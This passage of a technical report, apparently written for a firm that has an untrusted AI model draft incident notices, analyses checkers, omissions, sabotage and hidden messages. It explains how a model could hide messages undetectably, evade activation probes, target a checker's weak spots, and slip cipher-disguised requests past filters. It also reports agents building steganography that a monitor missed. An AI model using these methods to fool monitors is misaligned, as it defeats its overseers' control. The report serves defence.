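Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if bad notices are rare. Suppose that 1% of the firm's 1,000 daily notices contain an error, and that the checker flags 90% of bad notices and 5% of good ones. It then flags nine of the 10 bad notices and about 50 of the 990 good ones. The analysts therefore review about 59 notices a day, of which only nine (15%) contain an error. At five minutes each, the reviews take about five hours.

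The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The third row uses GauntletScore's average rates as if they applied to whole notices.

| Bad notices | Bad notices flagged | Good notices flagged | Real flags | False alarms | Errors missed | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 48% |
| 1% | 77% | 18% | 8 | 179 | 2 | 4% |
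| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 10 | 67% |

The last row may be closer to reality for free summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. The rates for the latest models from four leading developers ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. In the last row, the flags are more useful, but ten bad notices reach customers every day.

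Published error rates usually apply to single claims, and a notice with several claims is more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a good notice contains six claims and the checker wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims, about 70% of good notices will have at least one flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. To flag only 5% of good notices, the checker could wrongly reject no more than about 0.9% of supported claims.

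Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, found the same pattern with tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. They assumed that 2% of references were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most reliable flags of the independent tools they compared, but only about 16% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss about half of the invented references.

False-alarm rates can also change without warning. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September on the same test, apparently because the hosted service had changed. Rewording the prompt changed rates by 10 to 37 percentage points for the same model. The firm should therefore repeat its own test regularly and whenever it changes the checker's model or prompt.

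Reviewers may stop reading carefully when five out of six flags are false. The firm can reduce their load by using an ordinary program to check names and numbers, where false alarms are easier to eliminate, and by showing each doubtful claim next to the passage it came from. It should also review some notices that the checker passed. In the case shown in the first row of the table, reading 50 of these at random each day would uncover a missed error about once every 19 days. That is slow, but without it the firm would not know how many errors it was missing.

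### Supported sentences that add up to a misleading notice

Suppose a reviewer removes the phishing email and corrects the number of records. Every claim in the notice now passes, but the notice still omits the intruder's second account. The customer will probably conclude that the incident is over even though the intruder can still log in.

Omissions like this can be more common than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements. A checker that starts from the summary can't find an omission, because the summary has no sentence about the missing fact.

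Emphasis and order can also mislead, even when the facts are unchanged. If a notice opens with the outage and leaves the customer records to the last line, a busy reader may take in only the outage. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often summaries changed the framing of their source, for example from positive to neutral. Most of the models tested did so in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the small model Phi-3-mini in 34.5%. In product reviews, the most common change was to tone down praise. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine newer models tended to move news articles towards the political centre when summarising them. The firm's notices could become slanted in the same way, though neither result suggests bad intentions.

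Overgeneralisation is a borderline case. If the report states that an update failed on two of 40 laptops, a notice might state that "the update fails on laptops". A strict checker should reject this, but a lenient one could accept it because the sentence doesn't specify how many. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific work, written by ten models, for such changes. It counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a quantity, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation that the original didn't make. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

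ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised more often when asked to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad generalisation, compared with 65 of its summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. All these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, the firm would do better to give specific rules, such as keeping the past tense and all counts like "two of 40", because a checker can also enforce them.

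### Checking from the report to the notice

To find omissions, the check has to run in the other direction:

1. Before the model writes the notice, an analyst marks the facts that the customer must learn.
2. A checker looks for a passage in the notice that entails each marked fact.
3. If it finds none, a person adds the fact, or a program inserts a sentence that somebody has written in advance.

In the example, the analyst might mark the stolen password, the 212 records and the second account. The corrected notice covers the first two but omits the account, so it fails the check. The firm can control order similarly, by requiring that any fact the customer must act on comes first.

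Marking facts takes time, and an analyst may forget one. Lin and colleagues automated this step for hospital records using summaries that clinicians had already written. For 5,000 hospital stays, they used a model to label which sentences in each record the clinician's summary covered. They then trained a second model to predict this for new records. When an AI system writes a summary, their program selects the 100 sentences that a clinician would most likely have included, and another model checks whether the summary covers them.

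Two doctors reviewed the ten most important apparent omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose model judged which sentences were important. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. A firm with several years of notices written by its analysts could train a similar system, but the system would tend to miss whatever the analysts habitually left out.

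Recognising that a fact is missing can be difficult even when the checker knows which fact to look for. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. They measured how often a method gave a higher omission score to a summary that lacked its fact than to one that included it. Guessing would score 50%, and the best of the methods they compared with their own, an entailment model, scored 64%.

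Their own method changes the fact in the source and uses a language model to measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes. If the summary includes the original fact, its probability should fall noticeably. This worked 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, but only about 60% once the researchers allowed for the effect of harmless rewording. The models were all fairly small, and stronger ones might do better. It is safer to have an ordinary program copy the few most important facts from a form into the notice.

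### Deliberate errors

Most of these results come from accidental errors. The unsupported claims in LLM-AggreFact are mostly mistakes that ordinary systems made while doing their assigned task. Gupta excludes deliberate evasion and warns that a model with access to the permitted names and numbers could write misleading claims that pass all four gates.

Tests with planted errors come closer to sabotage. Gharsallah and colleagues had a model plant plausible errors, and they cite an earlier experiment in which AI judges missed more than half of the planted flaws on average. They also cite evidence that two specialised checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, give higher scores when a text is padded with empty phrases such as "the document discusses". Checking each claim separately and rejecting the notice if any claim fails should make padding less effective. But nobody chose the planted errors in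 these tests to get past a particular checker, as a saboteur would.

The average detection rate would also be a poor guide to how many of a saboteur's errors a checker catches. If the checker catches 93% of errors in one kind of text and 58% in another, an untrusted model can put its errors where fewer are caught. It can also avoid false statements and instead leave out the second account, or mention it in a subordinate clause near the end.

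The firm can test for this by giving a capable model or a person the checker's rules and a set of reports, and asking for notices that would lead the customer to a wrong decision without triggering a flag. The share that gets through is a better estimate of the checker's value against an untrusted model than any benchmark score. The estimate may still be too optimistic, since the untrusted model could be better than the tester at writing such notices. The test also covers only notices that mislead the customer, so it would miss a notice that passes every check but carries a message to somebody else in its choice of words.

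## Why reading an output cannot rule out a hidden message

A model that has been tampered with can hide a message in its choices between correct wordings. If a free-text notice has 40 places where either of two words would be correct, the model can choose words that spell out a message for a receiver who knows the code. A model that hasn't been tampered with also chooses between those words, but for no particular reason. Because the notice contains no errors, an inspector has to look for the message in the word choices.

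The inspector could expose a crude scheme by looking for odd patterns in those choices, but a well-designed scheme leaves no such patterns.

### Leaks that nobody planned

Wording can reveal a secret even when nobody has designed a code. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but a second model could often work it out from the story. One model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters didn't leak the word, but models with 12 billion or more, from two different families, leaked heavily.

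*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in routine work. When a model correctly refused to reveal a secret, its other outputs still carried some information about that secret. This is another reason for the firm to remove the access key beforehand, rather than tell the model not to mention it.

Accidental leaks like these are fairly easy to find, since another model can pick up the hints. A saboteur can do better by using a secret key, a string known only to the sender and the receiver. (This key has nothing to do with the access key in the report.)

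### What makes a hidden message undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats inspection as a choice between two explanations. Either the text is ordinary, and comes from a probability distribution P_C, or it carries a hidden message, and comes from a distribution P_S. The security of the scheme depends on how much the two distributions differ, measured by their relative entropy:

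D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

This is zero only if the distributions are identical. The scheme is then perfectly secure, and an inspector without the key can do no better than guess.

Suppose an honest model would write "customers" in 90% of notices and "clients" in 10%. A tampered-with model uses each word half the time to send one bit per notice. The relative entropy is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. An inspector can learn little from a single notice, since both words are normal. But in a day's 1,000 notices, the honest model would write "clients" about 100 times and the tampered-with model about 500 times, so counting the words would reveal the difference. In general, if the inspector accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing the scheme falls exponentially with the number of independent messages. At 0.53 bits, it eventually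 falls by about 31% with each extra notice.

A more careful saboteur would keep the 90:10 split, which is possible because an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, and so do an honest model's choices. The word can then carry at most 0.47 bits per notice, the entropy of a 90:10 choice. The relative entropy is zero, so counting words in even a million notices would reveal nothing.

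Giving the inspector the original report doesn't change this. Cachin's definition allows for background information that everyone knows, which here means comparing the model's notices with those an honest model would write from the same report.

Cachin assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key, that everyone knows the distribution of ordinary texts, and that the inspector reads the texts without altering them. He also warns that the definition is only as good as its description of ordinary texts. For example, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden if ordinary messages were random strings of bits, but a prison warden would not let prisoners exchange random strings.

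Cachin assumes an inspector with unlimited computing power, while Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, consider one with realistic limits. They start from a US Department of Defense guide to covert channels, which recommends restricting any channel that is too expensive to eliminate and auditing it for misuse, and ask whether an auditor could detect the misuse.

Their definition is a game in which an inspector requests texts from a sender and has to work out whether all of them hide messages or none do. The inspector knows how the scheme works, how likely each ordinary text is and what the sender has written so far, and can choose the messages to hide. Only the key is secret. The scheme is secure if no inspector with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing.

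Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions. The sender must be able to produce ordinary texts that fit what it has already sent, but it doesn't have to know the probability of each text. A language model can do this by design. The definition also covers other things an observer can see, such as the length of a pause.

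### How much an undetectable message can carry

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) identifies which schemes are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, and which of those carry the most information. It does this using couplings, which link two random quantities without changing the probability distribution of either.

If somebody flips two fair coins separately, their joint entropy is 2 bits, and seeing one reveals nothing about the other. Gluing them together so that they always match reduces their joint entropy to 1 bit, and seeing one then reveals the other. A person who sees only one coin can't tell whether it is glued to another, because it lands heads half the time either way.

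In steganography, the encrypted message takes the place of one coin and the text takes the place of the other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it is a coupling of the two. The information that the text S carries about the message M is

I(M; S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M, S)

Perfect security fixes H(S), because the texts must have the same distribution as ordinary ones. So the scheme carries the most information when the joint entropy H(M, S) is lowest. For the coins, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits when they are separate and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit when they are glued.

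The researchers hid 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2, an early language model, and of models that generate speech and images. The distributions of ordinary and altered outputs differed by no more than the computer's rounding errors. On realistic outputs, the best version of the method carried more information than three less secure methods. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method makes some errors and is slow with a language model's full vocabulary.

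*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) adapted the computational definition to language models. Without the key, an inspector can't feasibly distinguish the original model from one that hides messages, even by sending both many prompts. The receiver needs the key and the response but not the prompt, so an accomplice could read a message hidden in a notice without seeing the report.

The table compares what these results assume.

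| Work | Secret key | Knowledge of ordinary texts | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachin | Sender and receiver share one | Everyone knows the distribution | Reads only, with unlimited computing power |
| Hopper and colleagues | Sender and receiver share one | The sender can produce samples, and the inspector may know the distribution | Reads only, with realistic computing power |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Sender and receiver share one | Everyone knows the distribution | Reads only, with unlimited computing power |
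| Zamir | Sender and receiver share one | The sender has the model's probabilities, and the receiver doesn't need them | Sends many prompts, with realistic computing power |

*Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) shows that two parties who have never exchanged a secret can still communicate undetectably. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and cannot hold against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

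### What a clean inspection is worth

These results limit what the firm can learn from reading notices. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody has tampered with the model, and an inspector then reads a month's notices and finds nothing suspicious. If every saboteur would use a perfectly secure scheme, the chance is still 2%. If half would use a crude scheme that the inspector always catches, and the rest a perfectly secure one, the chance falls to about 1%, and reading more notices can't lower it further.

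Inspection is still worth doing, because it catches crude schemes and a suspicious pattern is evidence of tampering. But finding no pattern doesn't prove there is no message.

The result doesn't apply to a task with no free choices. Zamir points out that nobody can undetectably hide a message in the output of a model with no randomness, because any change to its one possible output would be visible. The same is true of a form whose check allows only one answer per field.

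Turning off the random draws isn't enough to rule out a hidden message. A tampered-with model without randomness still picks one word from each pair of interchangeable words, and the firm doesn't know which word an untampered model would have picked. The firm needs the correct output, or a trusted copy of the model, for comparison.

An undetectable message has to fit within the entropy of the text's free choices. A text to which the honest model gives probability *p* can undetectably carry at most about log₂(1/*p*) hidden bits. If the honest model is equally likely to use either word in each of the notice's 40 pairs, the limit is 40 bits. If it prefers one word 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 19 bits on average. More predictable wording leaves less room for undetectable messages, but a saboteur who is willing to risk detection can still use all 40 bits.

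The firm also has an advantage over the inspector in the theory, because it runs the model. Many undetectable schemes need control over the software that picks each word, which here belongs to the firm. Tampered weights can change only the probabilities from which the software draws, not the random draws themselves. The firm could compare these probabilities with those from a trusted copy of the original model. Without such a copy, it may not be able to tell a suspicious probability from a harmless one.

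Finally, the theory of undetectability assumes that the text reaches the receiver unchanged. If the firm rewords each notice before sending it, the hidden message may not survive.

### How much language models have hidden

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a way to hide a text inside an unrelated one with the same number of tokens. In one example, a recipe for roast boar hides a paragraph attacking Julius Caesar, and anyone with the key can recover the original exactly. An open model with 8 billion parameters was enough, and a laptop could hide or recover a text as long as the paper's abstract in seconds.

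The researchers used a language model to estimate how plausible the disguised texts were, and the scores fell within the range for 1,000 real Reddit posts. But a disguised text was usually less probable than the text hidden inside it, so someone who had both could often tell which was the disguise. The method has no formal guarantee of security.

The method is also less of a threat to the firm than the equal lengths suggest. The disguised texts didn't have to be faithful to anything, whereas a notice rewritten as a recipe would fail the first check. The method also works well only when the hidden text is predictable. When the researchers tried to hide a random-looking string of 32 characters, similar to an access key, the result was gibberish.

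Zamir's method has a formal guarantee and can carry any kind of message, but its demonstration hid much less. It encoded two initials, in ten bits, in about 150 words of an email asking a professor for an easier exam. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, the published version of the work, reports that the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the length of the response. Zamir didn't try to maximise the rate, yet the demonstration's ten bits already equal the limit the firm has promised for each notice.

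In these experiments, people designed the schemes and wrote the software. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do both. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a computer on which it could run code without asking permission, a copy of Zamir's paper, and instructions to build a working scheme. It succeeded, and did so again when it had to find the paper online and when it had to supply its own language model to write the texts.

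In another test, the agent had to add a scheme to existing software without another developer noticing. It succeeded again, and a second copy of Opus 4.6 that was checking for hidden schemes missed this one. The agent failed only when the researchers gave it an innocent task and placed the instruction inside the research paper.

The researchers ran very few trials, and they told the agent to build the schemes, so the results show that it can build them but not whether it would without being told. The results are still a good reason to give the notice-writing model no tools. Rippin and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring tool use, because an inspector who sees only the final messages misses the code that produced them.

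Two agents that want to communicate must also use the same scheme, key and settings. Rippin and colleagues asked Anthropic models to plan a scheme for a partner they couldn't consult, collecting 100 plans from each model in each of eight situations. The plans often used the same general method, but when the scheme had to be undetectable, no two plans matched on every necessary setting. The researchers caution that a larger sample might have contained some matches, and these models had no tools. A saboteur who plants the key and settings in the model avoids this problem.

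Without tools, models are less reliable at hiding messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash short messages to hide in answers to everyday requests, along with one of six rules for encoding them. Each model then tried to read the messages in its own answers. All three models are smaller and cheaper than their developers' best, so the strongest models can probably do more.

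Under one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the message from 331 of its 400 answers. The researchers' original checking program found no messages in any of the 400, because it tested for a different pattern. After examining the answers, the researchers added tests for six more patterns, which revealed messages in 706 of the experiment's 7,200 texts. Gemini wrote 675 of them, Claude 23 and GPT 8. The new tests found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

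This is a problem for any inspector who searches for known codes. The researchers' program missed hundreds of encodings even though the researchers knew each hidden message and each encoding rule, neither of which the firm's inspector would know.

A model's success at reading messages can also be misleading. In 58 texts, the researchers changed a single character of the hidden message. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times, so it was probably guessing a likely word from part of the evidence. Such guessing helps with ordinary words but wouldn't recover a random access key. Models also differ widely in how many messages they can read. On the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. If one model finds no message in a notice, the firm therefore shouldn't conclude that the notice is clean.

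### Looking for the secret inside the model

If the firm has the model's weights, it can examine the model as well as its notices. A running model produces activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to calculate its output. A model that is about to send a secret has to represent that secret somewhere in its activations. A probe is a small program trained to recover particular information from these numbers.

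*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a threat much like the firm's. A bank runs an open model on its own computers to keep its data private, but somebody has trained the model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in text that the bank publishes. Inspecting the output helps little, because this training needn't change the model's writing any more than harmless additional training does.

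The researchers trained five open models to hide a four-character (32-bit) secret in a 32-token reply. They then trained two kinds of probe to recover the secret from the activations. If a probe recovered the secret much more easily from a trained model than from the original, they classified the trained model as suspicious. At least one kind of probe flagged each of the five models.

Next, they trained the models further to hide the secret from probes. This training used only the simpler kind of probe, but neither kind caught any of the resulting models. The extra training also made the hidden messages more reliable.

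| Model | Secrets recovered exactly, before evasion training | Secrets recovered exactly, after it | Average drop in benchmark scores from the original model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 70.1% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 72.7% | 5.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | 79.2% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | 58.2% | 1.3 |

A 100-word notice has about 130 tokens, so at this rate it could hold the whole 128-bit access key. If each quarter of the key were as likely to get through as these secrets were, between 11% and 39% of notices would carry the whole key without error. The true figure would probably be lower, because the models in the experiment didn't have to keep their replies faithful to a source. But a receiver who saw several notices containing the same key could use them to correct the errors.

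Westphal and colleagues then found a way to restore detection. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model can hide a secret from probes in this way only by mixing it with incidental variation, such as differences in how prompts are worded. So they removed most of that variation by testing the models on prompts built from a single sentence, changing only the topic. Both kinds of probe then distinguished all five models from the originals, while the models still hid the secrets accurately.

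The firm could run a similar test before using a model, by putting dummy keys into reports with nearly identical wording. It would need access to the model's activations and a clean original for comparison, and a firm that uses somebody else's model over the internet usually has neither. The probes also looked only for secrets in the prompt, so they might miss a message a saboteur stored in the weights.

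It is unclear how long this advantage would last. The models learned to evade probes before the researchers introduced the fixed wording, and a saboteur who expected that wording might train against it too. However, the researchers counted a model as suspicious only if every layer they examined looked abnormal. A more sensitive rule might have caught some of the evasive models, though with more false alarms. Westphal and colleagues conclude that probes can expose hidden behaviour but aren't a complete defence.

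### Why a weaker filter can miss harmful text

The firm may also use filters, programs that block harmful reports before the model reads them or harmful notices before customers do. Filters usually have to run faster and use less computing power than the model, or checking would take as much computing as writing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that this difference in computing power creates a weakness.

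Ball and colleagues' main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that recovering it takes a chosen amount of computation, while creating the puzzle takes very little. Solving the best-known kind requires squaring a number repeatedly, and cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The theorem establishes that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such prompts from innocent ones.

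Two further theorems cover filters that may run longer than the model, within realistic limits. The proof requires only one-way functions if the attacker and the model share a secret key, but it requires public-key encryption if the model has a public key that the filter also has.

Filtering the output can fail as well. For any model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof of this result also relies on time-lock puzzles, and on a standard of harm that the filter can't access directly.

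The theorems show only that some models behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof are contrived, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum network. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes a simpler attack, in which researchers disguised forbidden requests with a basic cipher. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the models decoded and answered them.

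The firm's reports are a good place to hide such a request, because they often contain random-looking strings copied from an intruder's files. A small filter can't reliably identify which of these strings the model might decode into an instruction. The firm would do better to remove any string that isn't needed for the notice.

The argument is much weaker for narrow tasks. The theorem about prompts applies only when there are many possible innocent prompts, so that a harmful one can hide among them. If the model receives only a few fields with fixed options, a program can check them against a list. Ball and colleagues also note that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to judge. If every field in the firm's form has one right answer and the checker has those answers, it can reject every harmful form, however much more computing power the model has. A list of permitted answers isn't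 enough for a free-text notice, because the filter would have to judge what a customer will conclude from 100 words and what they will do next.

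## Rewriting outputs to remove hidden messages

If a second system rewords the notice, it can destroy a hidden message that the firm hasn't found, even one that no inspector could detect. For example, if the untrusted model sends a bit by choosing between "customers" and "clients", the receiver sees the second system's choice instead.

### From telegrams to network traffic

Postal censors used the same idea when they deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998, *On The Limits of Steganography*). One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the receiver replied, "is father dead or deceased?", presumably because they had been expecting a particular word.

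These censors were active wardens because they altered the material they handled, while a passive warden only reads it. Anderson and Petitcolas argue that an active warden can replace a sender's free choices with noise if the warden knows those choices as well as the sender does and can separate them cleanly from the content. Otherwise, the warden can only reduce how much hidden information gets through.

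For example, if the rewriter makes half of a notice's 40 word choices at random and leaves the rest alone, about a quarter of the hidden bits will be wrong, and the receiver can't tell which ones. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives a capacity of about 0.19 bits per choice, or 7.5 bits for the whole notice, compared with 40 before. To reduce the capacity to zero, the rewriter has to make all 40 choices itself.

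*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) describes a warden built into a firewall. Computers send data in packets, and a sender can hide a message in the parts of a packet that can vary without affecting delivery. The warden aims for "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of accuracy that is acceptable to users but low enough to destroy hidden messages. Written specifications define what each part of a packet means, so the warden can eliminate some covert channels completely. Images have no such specification, so a warden can add only as much noise as viewers will tolerate.

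The firm's notices fall in between. The report determines most of the facts in them, but no specification of English lists which words can replace each other. Normalisation covers the choices that the firm can list in advance, such as date formats, but rewording whole sentences requires a second language model.

### What the second model must be trusted for

The second model has as many free choices as the first, so the firm has to trust it not to send messages of its own or preserve the first model's. A second copy of the untrusted model is therefore a poor option, because it might recognise the code and keep it.

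A trusted model is often less capable than an untrusted one, but it may still be able to reword a 100-word summary, which is easier than condensing a report to that length. The firm needs the untrusted model only if the trusted one can't condense the report well itself.

The rewriter should receive the notice but not the report, so that it can't disclose anything the notice left out. It also shouldn't have tools, because the notice may contain an injected instruction. Even without tools, the rewriter could follow an instruction to leave certain words unchanged. An ordinary program can partly guard against this by counting the pairs of neighbouring words the two versions share and rejecting a rewrite that barely changes the notice.

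### Rewriting every notice or only the suspicious ones

Rewriting costs money and can introduce errors, so a firm may be tempted to rewrite only the notices that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested how much protection this gives. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters wrote 160 short answers on ten topics. The researchers then made versions with hidden messages of three kinds:

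- in the choice of each token, with about one bit per token
- in synonyms, with one to four bits per answer
- in invisible characters, with eight bits per answer

They confirmed that a receiver could read every message before any defence was applied. The main comparison uses the 104 answers for which all three methods worked. An ordinary program removed invisible characters. For the rest, Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, reworded the text with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. The table compares rewriting everything with rewriting only what a detector flagged, at two settings.

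| Result, out of 104 | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean texts altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The same rewriter stopped 103 synonym messages in one arrangement but only one in the arrangement with the cautious detector, so a better rewriter would hardly have helped there. The cautious detector did better with token-choice messages, at least some of which left visible damage such as "schedulING". A synonym message might change only one ordinary word.

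At the sensitive setting, the firm would alter about a third of its clean notices and still let through about 31% of the synonym messages. If messages were hidden with an undetectable scheme, the detector would flag them only as often as it flags clean text. The sensitive setting would then miss about 66% of them, and the cautious setting would miss 99%. If the firm relies on rewriting, it should rewrite every notice.

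Network engineers reached a similar rule earlier. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, recommend normalising everything a system can normalise correctly, even where an attack seems unlikely, because this can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory also argued for sending all traffic through active wardens, because a system that waits to detect an attack before responding may act too late.

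In a test with a sensitive detector and 48 of the answers, Dimgba and Williams also let the sender react to failure. After four rounds, a sender that switched methods whenever a message failed had got 12 of 48 messages through, compared with six for a sender that never switched. The difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Adding randomness to the rewriting didn't help, and 10 of 312 synonym messages survived it.

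The result of 103 out of 104 isn't a general success rate, because the models were small, the sender chose from a fixed set of methods, and none of those methods was provably undetectable. A message also counted as stopped if the decoder couldn't recover all of it, so part of a message may sometimes have got through. More capable models may be harder to stop. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), agents had worked out a shared code, and rewording their final messages reduced the rate of successful readings from 98.8% to 45%.

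### Messages carried by meaning

Rewording can't remove a hidden message carried by a text's meaning without changing that meaning. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story in which the places and their order encode a message. Removing it would mean reworking the plot.

A notice has less room for this, but still some. If a report contains eight facts worth mentioning and the notice can fit three, the model can choose them in 56 ways and put them in six orders, giving 336 possibilities, or about 8.4 bits. Even a perfect rewriter that chose all the wording itself would leave all 8.4 bits if it kept the facts and their order.

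Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested this kind of message in the reasoning that models write before answering. Each step carried one bit, set by whether it showed a certain pattern of thought, such as anticipating how the approach might fail. For comparison, the researchers also sent messages using set phrases associated with the same pattern. Each text carried about four to six bits on average. They then told a model to reword each text without changing its meaning. The table shows how often the receiver still recovered the whole message.

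| Model | Maths, pattern of thought | Maths, set phrases | Science, pattern of thought | Science, set phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 18% | 99% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 78% | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 66% | 43% | 89% | 76% |

Patterns of thought survived rewording better than set phrases in every case. But set phrases still survived in most of the science answers, so the rewording was too light to remove even messages carried by words. The table shows the pattern that worked best. With MiMo-V2.5-Pro, two other patterns got only 33% and 16% of messages through on the science questions.

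The choice of rewriter also mattered. In these tests, each model reworded its own texts. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro reworded them instead, recovery on the maths problems rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen's texts and fell by 38 for DeepSeek's. The firm should therefore test its chosen rewriter on text from the model it plans to use.

Zhou and May then told the rewriter which pattern carried the message and asked it to remove that pattern. On the science questions, recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, to between 20% and 41%. This defence requires knowing or guessing the pattern, and it may remove useful content. For example, a warning in a notice that a backup might fail could carry a hidden bit and also be something the customer needs to know.

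The firm can better deal with this kind of message by stopping the untrusted model from choosing the content. If the check against the analyst's marked facts also rejects any facts the analyst didn't mark, and a rule sets the order of the facts, the rewriter only has to deal with the wording.

### Measuring what rewriting removes

To find out whether rewriting works, the firm needs to measure how much hidden information a text carries before and after. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose doing this by comparing two readers. The receiver knows the code. The other reader, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements:

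gap = (receiver's score with the text − without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − without it)

Suppose the secret is whether a customer paid a ransom, and both readers guess correctly half the time without the notice. With the notice, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 55%. Their improvements are 45 and 5 points, so the gap is 40 points. If rewriting the notice lowers the receiver's score to 60% and leaves the sentinel's at 55%, the gap falls to 5 points, and rewriting has removed most of the hidden information. The sentinel's 5-point improvement is also a leak, though one that any careful reader could pick up, so a notice can reveal something about the secret even when the gap is zero.

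Anwar and colleagues applied this to summaries of loan applications. They trained models to reveal each applicant's nationality (English or Welsh) in one of six ways, and to approve or reject applications based on the summaries. In their artificial data, nationality determined the correct decision. The models got every decision right, while a reader who couldn't work out the nationality could get only about 70% right.

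The researchers then had a model reword 1,000 summaries of each kind under two sets of instructions. The gentle instructions were to use a standard style and keep every detail. The thorough ones were to disrupt any possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| What revealed the nationality | Receiver correct after gentle rewriting | Receiver correct after thorough rewriting | Gap before | Gap after gentle rewriting | Gap after thorough rewriting |
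|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
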